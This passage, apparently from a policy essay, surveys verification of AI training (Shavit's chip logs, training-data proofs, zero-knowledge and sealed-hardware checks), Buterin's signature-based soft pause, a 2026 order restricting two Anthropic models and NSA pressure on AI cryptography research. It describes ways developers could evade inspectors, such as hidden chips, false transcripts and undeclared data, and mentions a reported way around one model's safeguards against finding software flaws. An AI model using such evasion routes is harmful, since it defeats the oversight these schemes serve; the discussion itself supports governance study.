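Shavit's 2023 scheme connects the chip logs to a "training transcript", which contains the settings, the data in order and saved copies of the weights. The developer would give inspectors only hashes of it. Software on an isolated cluster that both sides trust would later retrain short segments to check that the transcript led to the logged weights, and then test the transcript against the rules. Shavit assumed an opponent who cheats only when unlikely to be caught. The paper contains no experiment and leaves open how to rule out a false transcript that leads to the same weights.

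Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to read the logs and look for tampering. If 1 per cent of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors checked 300, the probability of missing all of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. This chance depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on the total number. If only 0.1 per cent took part, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance.

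Detection also requires that an inspected chip hold evidence of the prohibited training run. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip that spent 30 days on the training run has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one snapshot from it. The possibility that a chip holds none lowers the overall chance of detection only slightly, to 94 per cent.

The largest runs are the easiest to catch. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, at the speed assumed earlier for cloud customers. If the company owned 100,000 chips, ten random checks would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of those used in the run. Small runs require many more checks. Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to make 24,300 checks a year on an owner of 100,000 H100s to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 spread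 over a year, and 771 to catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ operations. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the job would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. For a fixed size of run, the number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the number of chips.

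### Proving what data trained a model

In a second 2023 paper, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked on Shavit's open problem, looking for ways to tell a true transcript from a false one. They assumed that the inspector could see the data, code and weights and would keep them safe, and left privacy for later work.

One of their methods makes the developer hash the dataset and use the result to set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in the dataset would completely change the order, so the developer cannot easily invent another dataset that fits the saved weights. Another method relies on a temporary effect of training. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it better than similar text it has not seen, but this advantage fades. The inspector can test whether each saved copy of the weights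 shows this effect on the data supposedly used just before it was saved.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. Using 1 per cent of the data, the new tests took about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. They exposed several kinds of false transcript, including one that joined two separate runs. But the memory test could not detect undeclared data, because the inspector didn't know which passages to try. Retraining a segment revealed such data only if the inspector chose the right segment. A developer who added a modest amount of data to a few segments could escape detection, and the compute used to train on it would also be undeclared.

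The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, because nobody can commit in advance to data that the model has yet to produce. This gap matters more now than it did in 2023.

### What later work has measured

In 2025 zero-knowledge proofs still looked impractical for large training runs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) roughly estimated that a proof would take 500,000 times as much computing as the work it proved. At that rate, proving a $140 million training run would cost $70 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to avoid most of this cost by having the GPUs train in the ordinary way and proving only random samples of the training.

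Other researchers have proved individual training steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) did this for an image model with 10 million parameters. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did it for a model with 13 billion, but only for a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that adjusts a small add-on to a finished model. When Xia and colleagues ran the same system on a 7-billion-parameter model, each proof took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself. A leading developer's training run can have millions of steps.

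*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to verify a finished model's test score without verifying its training. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This could help enforce a rule against dangerous abilities, but it cannot show how much compute was used to train the model.

Trusted execution environments add much less overhead when they recheck only a sample of the work. In the method from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary chips do the fine-tuning and record hashes, and the sealed environment later recomputes selected blocks. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a similar check for training methods that add random noise to protect people's data.

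| Work | What it checks | Largest test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Which data trained a model | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One training step | 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion parameters | About 4 minutes, plus 9 to commit |
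| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's test score | Main components at 13 billion parameters, with artificial data | 131 seconds, not counting the commitment |
| *Trusting What You Cannot See* | Sampled blocks of fine-tuning | 14 billion parameters | 11–36% extra training time across the models tested |
| *Towards TEE-Certified DP* | Sampled training steps | Models for small images | 13% extra time to check 2% of steps, 31% to check 5% |
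| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | A full training run | None yet | 2–10% (estimate for 405 billion parameters) |

None of these tests covers the complete training of a leading model. The estimate in the last row also leaves out mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres, all of which developers now use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider proving backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight, their riskiest task. *VeriLoRA* already proves backpropagation for fine-tuning, but in exact arithmetic that differs from what the GPUs compute.

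### Hidden chips and untrusted hardware

Random checks only cover chips on the inspectors' list, so if a government keeps 20,000 more in an undeclared data centre, inspectors will not find them however many declared chips they check. Shavit wanted governments to record every AI chip at the factory and keep a directory of owners, but admitted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

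A developer could also cheat by using a few hidden chips alongside its declared ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that uses 95 per cent of its compute, under inspection, to let a model practise tasks, which looks much like ordinary use. The developer then uses the remaining 5 per cent, in secret data centres, to calculate the changes to the model's weights. The proposed check on total operations would miss this unless inspectors could also tell what the practice was for.

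A chip's log is only as trustworthy as the firmware that writes it. Shavit noted that a chipmaker could conspire with the chip's owner to switch off the logging. Rival governments have particular reason to worry about this. In a working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya doubts that they would trust a commercial vendor to resist pressure from its own government. Without that trust, they could not rely on trusted execution environments alone.

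Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing all data that enters or leaves a data centre. Passive splitters would divide the light in the optical fibres, so that each side could check the hashes with its own equipment and neither would have to trust the other's chips. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The approach still requires guards and inspections to make sure no data leaves by another route.

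Under Cankaya's plan, the developer would take randomly chosen records into an isolated facility, where computers would check them and release only an agreed result. Cankaya would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, concludes that countries could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, using special monitoring hardware and a data centre verified by both sides. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a trusted AI model could read the secret records and report only its conclusion, but warns that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy.

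Even a perfect system will raise false alarms. Cankaya points out that a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit and corrupt a hash, so the two sides would need an agreed way to tell faults from cheating before accusing each other of breaking a treaty.

### Who sets the rule

Private verification answers Eric Hughes's objection better than Wei Dai's. Hughes wanted people to reveal as little as possible, and a developer who proves that a run stayed under a limit reveals far less than one who opens its files. Chaum's digital cash protected its users in a similar way, but they chose to use it and could spend it on whatever they liked. Under a compute treaty, the developer must produce the proof, and somebody else sets the limit and punishes those who exceed it. If companies know that inspectors cannot steal their secrets, they may resist less, which would make the state control that Dai opposed easier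 to impose.

The rule may also expand beyond a limit on compute. Cankaya thinks checking the total compute used in training would not be enough to catch secret AI development. He wants records detailed enough to identify every use of a model, and software that inspectors can update when the rules change. His examples include allowing only approved models and banning certain uses. The cryptography could hide customers' conversations from inspectors while a program searched them for forbidden requests.

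Shavit left personal computers out of his scheme because policing them would mean spying on individual citizens, which he called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Governments would find it harder to exempt personal computers if the compute needed to train a dangerous model kept falling at the rates Peter Barnett cites.

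## Defensive accelerationism and the proposed soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, has proposed building AI hardware that would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new approval every week. His ties to cypherpunk ideas make him an unlikely person to suggest this. Ethereum runs smart contracts of the kind Nick Szabo described, and in February 2026 Buterin proposed a new layer for the network that would better resist censorship, which he called "cypherpunk principled", according to Yellow's *Cypherpunk Principled, Non-Ugly Ethereum*. But he was born in 1994, so he inherited the cypherpunks' ideas and had no earlier position on encryption exports to abandon.

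### Speeding up defence

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in October 2023 calling for new enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin (2023) replied a month later in *My techno-optimism*, which mostly shared that enthusiasm. He pointed to a chart of life expectancy in which the two world wars are dips in a century of enormous gains, and argued that delaying progress by even a decade would be incredibly harmful. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone would not lead in the right direction.

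Buterin had also asked his followers whether, if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to use freely, they would rather let one party monopolise it or delay it for ten years. They voted overwhelmingly for delay on three platforms, with three different candidates for the monopolist. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, but many of them presumably like technology, so the result surprised him. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his own objection to plans for saving the world by "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

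Buterin named his alternative "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It aims to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without putting anyone in charge of them. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagined a pandemic in 2042. People carry pocket air testers, and software updates enable the testers to recognise the new virus within a day or so. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Together with widespread air filtering, that is enough to make the outbreak shrink without anyone having to order a lockdown.

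Encryption fits the same description, because it protects whoever uses it and needs no central authority. Buterin argues that free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easier, he says, people fight until the strongest side rules, or they hand power to a protector who never gives it back. Wei Dai similarly preferred to rely on tools rather than promises, but was worried about governments, while Buterin also wants protection from viruses, hackers and AI systems.

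### Liability first

Buterin found the AI safety community's criticism of his 2023 essay the most compelling. These critics argued that better vaccines and safer software might take decades, whereas AI as capable as people might be three years away and superintelligence another three. Speeding up the good technologies would then not be enough, and somebody would have to slow AI down. In his 2025 essay, Buterin therefore considered what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time short, without saying that the world was certainly in that position.

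He worried that regulation in general tends to fit the technology of the day. His example was SB-1047, a 2024 California bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a very good model for a reported $6 million. He also worried that governments usually exempt their armed forces from safety rules, because he thought armed forces were the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

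So he would start with liability, letting people sue for the damage an AI causes. He would hold users responsible because they decide what to do with a model, and this would push developers towards tools that follow their users' intentions. He also expected user liability to create less pressure for identity checks and surveillance than liability for the companies that build models or offer them as a service. Since some users are poor or anonymous, those companies might have to pay too. His most unusual suggestion was to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable as well. If an AI hacked a laboratory's machines and used them to make a virus, the laboratory would be partly liable, which would give every laboratory a reason to improve its security.

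Liability has an obvious gap because nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Buterin conceded that liability would not reach armies or others above the law. He would favor what he calls a soft pause if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular".

### One approval for every machine

The soft pause would cut the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. It would be used when a nearly superintelligent AI began to do things that risked catastrophic damage. Buterin thought that a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He also thought that with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, a runaway AI might lose a fight with humans that it would otherwise win.

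He mentions registering hardware and verifying its location as existing ideas for a pause, but prefers a cryptographic design. It would cover new industrial-scale AI hardware and leave consumer devices alone. He describes it in a few sentences, and in practice it would have to work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer adds a trusted security chip, which holds the public keys of three major international bodies. At least one of the three must have no military ties.
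2. Each week, all three bodies sign a short message, such as "hardware may run in week 14 of 2030".
3. The owner of a data centre downloads the three signatures and passes them to the machines.
4. The security chip in each machine checks the signatures. If all three are valid, the machine runs for another week. If one is missing, it stops.

The message contains no serial number or customer's name, so the signatures that keep one machine running will keep all the others running. The three bodies could not stop a Chinese company's hardware while leaving an American company's on, because the Chinese company could copy the American company's signatures. RAND's expiring licences would let an issuer single out one owner.

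The bodies could still try to cheat by announcing a pause and secretly giving the signatures to a favoured army. Buterin's optional extra step addresses this by having the security chip also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep and nobody can easily alter. The army could then use only published signatures, which everyone else could copy. The proof can be very short, so a small chip could check it without storing the whole blockchain. This matters more here than the proof's secrecy. The chip would still need a reliable way to tell the real blockchain from a fake one made by the army.

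The chip would also need a trustworthy clock. Otherwise an owner could switch off a machine for ten weeks, save the signatures and use them during a pause. Since each approval lasts a week, machines could keep running for up to seven days after a body refused to sign, which might be too long in a fast-moving emergency.

### Does it solve the problem of selective power?

This design answers several cypherpunk objections better than the American chip rules do. Nobody has to know who owns a machine, where it is or what it is computing, so Eric Hughes would have had few privacy objections. The design also suits Max More's 1998 principles, in which he preferred general rules to the discretion of officials. A government that wanted to exempt its army would need hardware made without the security chip, not just an exception in the law, and Buterin suggests random inspections to find such hardware.

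Buterin contrasts the scheme with export controls, which he says reflect a "we trust our side, but not the other side" philosophy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to accept a limit on its hardware. Buterin thought this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. If the world had to limit people, he wanted the limit to apply equally to everyone. His position is therefore poor evidence that the cypherpunks' heirs now support export controls, though he does accept a control built into hardware.

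Dai's objection to government control still applies, because the scheme would create a way to switch off most of the world's AI. Treating everyone equally makes that power harder to use for favouritism, but it also means the signers could not exempt a hospital that relied on the hardware.

Buterin expected the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices. That seems a weak deterrent, since most phones and laptops are online all day. He also expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, and a government that believed this would have a strong reason to cover laptops. Because of this forecast, he calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" and wants to use the extra time to build better defences.

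### The signers and the existing chips

Buterin does not name the three international bodies or explain who would choose them. The choice matters because the scheme needs all three signatures, so any one body could stop the world's industrial AI hardware by refusing to sign. A government that controlled that body could threaten to do this in an unrelated dispute. Someone who wanted to keep the hardware running despite a danger would have to control all three bodies or steal all three keys. The design therefore makes the hardware easier to stop than to keep running, which is sensible if runaway AI is the main fear.

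Requiring all three signatures also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose each body independently failed to sign on time in 1 per cent of weeks, for example because of a cyberattack or a strike. The chance of at least one unplanned shutdown in a year would be about 79 per cent. If any two signatures were enough, the chance would be about 1.5 per cent, but two bodies would have to withhold their signatures to start a pause. Letting the bodies sign several weeks in advance would also make accidental shutdowns less likely, but it would delay any pause.

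The hardware does not limit a pause to one or two years. The pause would last until all three bodies signed again. If one had collapsed or refused to sign, the owners would need a way to replace its key, and whoever could replace keys would have final control over the system.

The scheme covers only hardware made after it begins, so chips already in use would be unaffected. The signatures switch off every machine with the security chip at once, and the remaining 1 to 10 per cent of the world's compute is whatever the scheme never covered. Leaving consumer devices aside, if total compute doubled every year, all new hardware had the security chip, and the old hardware stayed in use, the signers could switch off 90 per cent of the total after a little over three years and 99 per cent after nearly seven.

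Old chips would become very valuable during a pause. A developer who had kept 10,000 H200s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months. A pause would need other measures for these chips, such as registration and inspections, which would bring back some of the intrusion that the signatures avoid. The pause would also need nearly every manufacturer, including Huawei, to take part.

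### Critics and replies

One user told Buterin in January 2025 that the proposal was naive unless armies enforced it, which the user was sure would not happen. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin agreed that it would be hard but said that other ways of pausing AI were harder. He argued that countries would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began. After that, a country that wanted to defect would have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation, whereas under an ordinary agreement it could secretly flip a few switches. His argument about new chips is persuasive if the security chip can resist tampering, but he did not explain in this reply what would make countries accept the hardware.

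Accelerationists object to the goal itself. In March 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, who runs the hardware company Extropic and promotes "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, under the name Beff Jezos. The programme notes for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) summarise e/acc as the belief that people should go faster because progress is the only way forward. Buterin had already replied to this view in his 2025 essay, arguing that fast, decentralised progress might prevent a dictatorship by one group but leaves everyone exposed if the technology favours attackers. Sooner or later, he argued, there may be a catastrophe, or someone will offer protection and take permanent control.

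The same essay partly supports the accelerationists. Buterin wrote that slowing technology is unstable because whoever cheats most gets ahead, and that such strategies cannot work forever, though he counted the limits on nuclear weapons as a success so far. His argument is consistent with a short pause, but it would be a serious objection to MIRI's treaty, which might have to last much longer.

Buterin has also resisted calls to slow down immediately. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. Buterin replied that it would be better to prepare a "pause button" that could later cut compute by 90 to 99 per cent, according to Asianet News' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (2025). He also wanted policymakers to distinguish huge data centres from small or decentralised ones. A construction halt would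 take effect at once, while the button needs years of new hardware first. If superintelligence is as close as some safety researchers fear, the button may not be ready in time.

Even if the soft pause worked, a year or two might be too little. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that their plan to move compute away from research on more capable AI would gain about a year. They call that most likely insufficient without a lasting policy to follow it.

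Buterin's latest argument is with Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who wanted to keep open what he called "plan C". Under this plan, safety-minded companies race to get as far ahead as possible, pause at the most dangerous point to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) considered this functionally the same as the cruder kind of American nationalism, because in both, people who think they are the good guys build the dangerous thing first. He appealed to a principle he had learned from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If several companies followed plan C, they would be racing each other.

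An advantage of plan C is that a leading company could begin it alone, whereas a soft pause needs three trusted institutions and the cooperation of nearly every chipmaker. Buterin's essay also suggests a "transparent sandbox", according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). This would physically split a model's weights between several jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control it.

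He is sympathetic to developers in China and elsewhere who release their weights, because he doesn't want other countries to depend on a few American companies. This fits his dislike of concentrated power, but open weights would make a soft pause less effective. The signers could stop the largest training runs but could not recall weights people had already downloaded, and hardware outside the scheme could keep running those models throughout the pause.

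## Controls on AI models and on cryptography research

Shutting down data centres does not remove copies of a model that people already have. The US government has therefore also tried to control the models themselves, and in late 2026 it reportedly asked AI companies to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption. These controls cover software and knowledge, as the encryption rules of the 1990s did, so the arguments made then about copying and free speech apply to them more directly than to chip controls.

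### Licences for model weights

BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered chips and also added the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" to the control list. A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Sending the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to any country would have required a licence, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

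The rule exempted open weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. The drafters had evidently accepted part of the futility argument, since a licence is useless for a file that anyone can download. A programmer who gave a model away, as Zimmermann gave away PGP, would have needed no licence, while a company sending a secret copy to a foreign partner would have needed one. But because of the exemption, the rule could keep an advanced model from foreign governments only as long as every developer of an equally good model kept its weights private.

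The Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, before anyone had to comply with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have stifled American innovation. Officials also planned a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two models by sending a letter to one company.

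### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026. In it, the US government directed the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available to fewer customers (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

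Anthropic had no way to block only foreigners at short notice. By the next day it had shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Americans therefore also lost access because of a rule about foreigners, much as the 1990s export rules had left them with weaker software. A company that checked every user's nationality would still have had to trace requests from automated programs, which may call a model on behalf of someone the company never sees.

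The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for finding software flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Press reports described a more serious danger. They said an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could reach the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

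This was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for exports the general rules may allow. The Commerce Department cited the 2018 export control law, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing that the models might reach such services. But it knew of no precedent for using the regulation to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

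It was also doubtful whether anyone had exported anything. The weights stayed with Anthropic and its hosting partners, and foreign users only sent questions and received answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that such remote use is not an export, and the pending Remote Access Security Act suggested that the department could not yet regulate it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

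On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. For a few days, selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public could not use Fable 5. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The remote access rule of November does not rely on the June claim that access to a model is an export.

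### Why someone might support chip controls and oppose the order

Anthropic wants stricter chip controls but objected to this order. It has a commercial reason for both positions, since chip controls hold back its Chinese rivals and the order cut off its own customers. Its stated objection was mainly to the procedure. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that no safeguards are perfect, and that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow way around its safeguards, new releases would essentially halt.

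Max More's 1998 principles would support that objection. But the chip controls and the order rest on the same 2018 law, which lets officials act quickly. That speed helps Anthropic when officials close a loophole for smugglers, but it hurt the company on 12 June.

Other supporters of chip controls could judge the order differently, depending on why they support the controls. Someone who wants to keep China behind would find it far too broad, because it also covered British and Canadian customers. Someone worried about misuse has more reason to approve of a power to cut off a dangerous model, but nationality is a poor predictor of misuse. For MIRI's purposes, the order showed that a government can get a model withdrawn within a day, but it did not limit the computing power Anthropic could use to train the next one.

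Fable 5 is only partly comparable to PGP. Copies of PGP had spread abroad before prosecutors could act, and nobody could switch them off. Anthropic could exclude people from the computers that ran Fable 5, so in this respect the model was more like a chip. If someone stole or published its weights, it would become much more like PGP.

Anthropic repeated one argument from the encryption dispute when it said that other models could do the same things. The judge in Phil Karn's case refused to consider that argument, and a court in an AI case might do the same.

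### Free speech and AI models

The encryption cases do not settle whether the First Amendment protects an AI model. *Junger v. Daley* held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that reasoning fits a model's weights less well. A training program calculates the weights, and nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads source code. They are closer to object code, on which Judge Fletcher expressed no view in Daniel Bernstein's case. But researchers do publish weights so that colleagues can study and change them. Needing a machine to understand the numbers may not rule out protection either, since the same is true of a digital recording of a symphony.

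Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. The government could defend a control on weights in the same way, though it would also have to produce the evidence of harm that *Junger* requires.

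Developers who publish weights for others to study would have the best claim to protection, and the 2025 rule exempted them. Under Robert Post's reasoning, a court could treat a company's transfer of secret weights to a customer much like a sale of hardware.

For hosted access, where the weights stay on the company's computers, the question is whether the model's answers are speech. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information, and in 1965 it struck down a law that held back communist propaganda mailed from abroad. A user could argue that the government may not hold back a model's answers either. But a court may regard a model as a tool. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

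The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but foreigners living in the United States do. The June order was therefore more open to challenge where it restricted people inside the country. If a judge treated a model's answers as speech, a licence requirement with no stated reasons would look much like the prior restraint that Fletcher condemned.

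Published research has the strongest protection because its purpose is to communicate ideas. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas about cryptography. But the protection is not absolute. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The government could have a strong argument for a similar order against a paper showing how to break the encryption that banks use.

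### The reported pause in cryptography research

In July 2026 Anthropic published this kind of research openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used one-key cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was ideal. The world was already moving to "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, and AI could test them before everyone depended on them.

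The companies then made discoveries that worried the government more. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The NSA also wanted them to confine later work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

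Reuters also reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Google had stopped such work in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October (Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026)). VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had paused. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a request (Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026)).

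The unnamed sources also said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and would let the agency see any significant findings first. The rules would also make it harder for commercial users to look for weaknesses in ciphers with AI. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Some foreign cryptographers feared that the government would classify their own work and forbid them to see it.

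In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause. They defended their testing and pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such work. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read this defence as resistance to limits on American research.

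OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more willing to accept government control. In a podcast released the next day, he said the government was right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results.

The joint statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs. A day earlier, Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, had welcomed coordination with the security agencies. She thought researchers should disclose a dangerous weakness responsibly so that others have time to respond. But she opposed slowing the research itself, because people trust a cipher only after many experts have tried to break it, and because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument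 does not depend on that.

Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work, and a pause protects against this better than secrecy does, because nobody can steal a method that has not been developed. But a pause also leaves defenders unable to prepare for weaknesses that the research might have found. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, a few more weeks could eliminate the American lead.

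The proposed first look raises a further problem. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might prefer to keep a useful weakness secret. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The New Crypto Wars*, recalls Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that became a US standard in the 2000s. Anyone who knew a secret relationship between its settings could predict its supposedly random output. In this case, though, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected.

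A request is also harder to challenge in court than an order. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing other people's speech, but a company that agrees to pause its own work is unlikely to sue. VandeHei, who generally approves of the NSA's approach, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". A company waiting to release a model may therefore have little choice but to agree to a request.

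### The precedent of the 1970s

The NSA's pressure on university cryptographers in the 1970s was also informal at first. In 1977 an NSA employee gave an unofficial warning about export law. A Stanford lawyer then worried about the legal risk to Martin Hellman's students, so Hellman presented their papers for them at a conference. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. Both applicants protested publicly, and the government lifted the orders within months.

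The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried to negotiate. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send cryptography papers to the NSA for review before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Voluntary review worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the future cypherpunk John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

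The reported 2026 proposals would go further than voluntary review because they would bar researchers without a clearance from doing the work. They may also be easier to impose, because in 2026 the NSA had to persuade a few companies that already keep much of their research secret, whereas in the 1970s it faced professors at many universities whose careers depended on publishing.

The NSA's concern has also changed, from new ciphers it might not be able to break in 1977 to new ways of breaking widely used ciphers in 2026. The cypherpunks wanted strong encryption for ordinary people, so they had good reason to oppose the earlier pressure. The same aim could justify keeping an attack secret for some months while people replace the cipher, because publishing it might expose their private messages.

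Such a secret method is much harder to control than a chip. Anyone who has it can email it abroad, and other researchers can find it on their own, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed by finding weaknesses separately. British intelligence mathematicians had worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption by the early 1970s and kept them secret, but Diffie and Hellman independently published the idea in 1976. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters.

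Chips could still affect who finds the next weakness first. If finding it takes as much computing power as the companies' warnings suggest, a shortage of chips could slow a foreign laboratory's search, but a pause at American companies would not. The shortage would help much less once the laboratory had stolen the method or read about it.

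## What the chip controls have achieved so far

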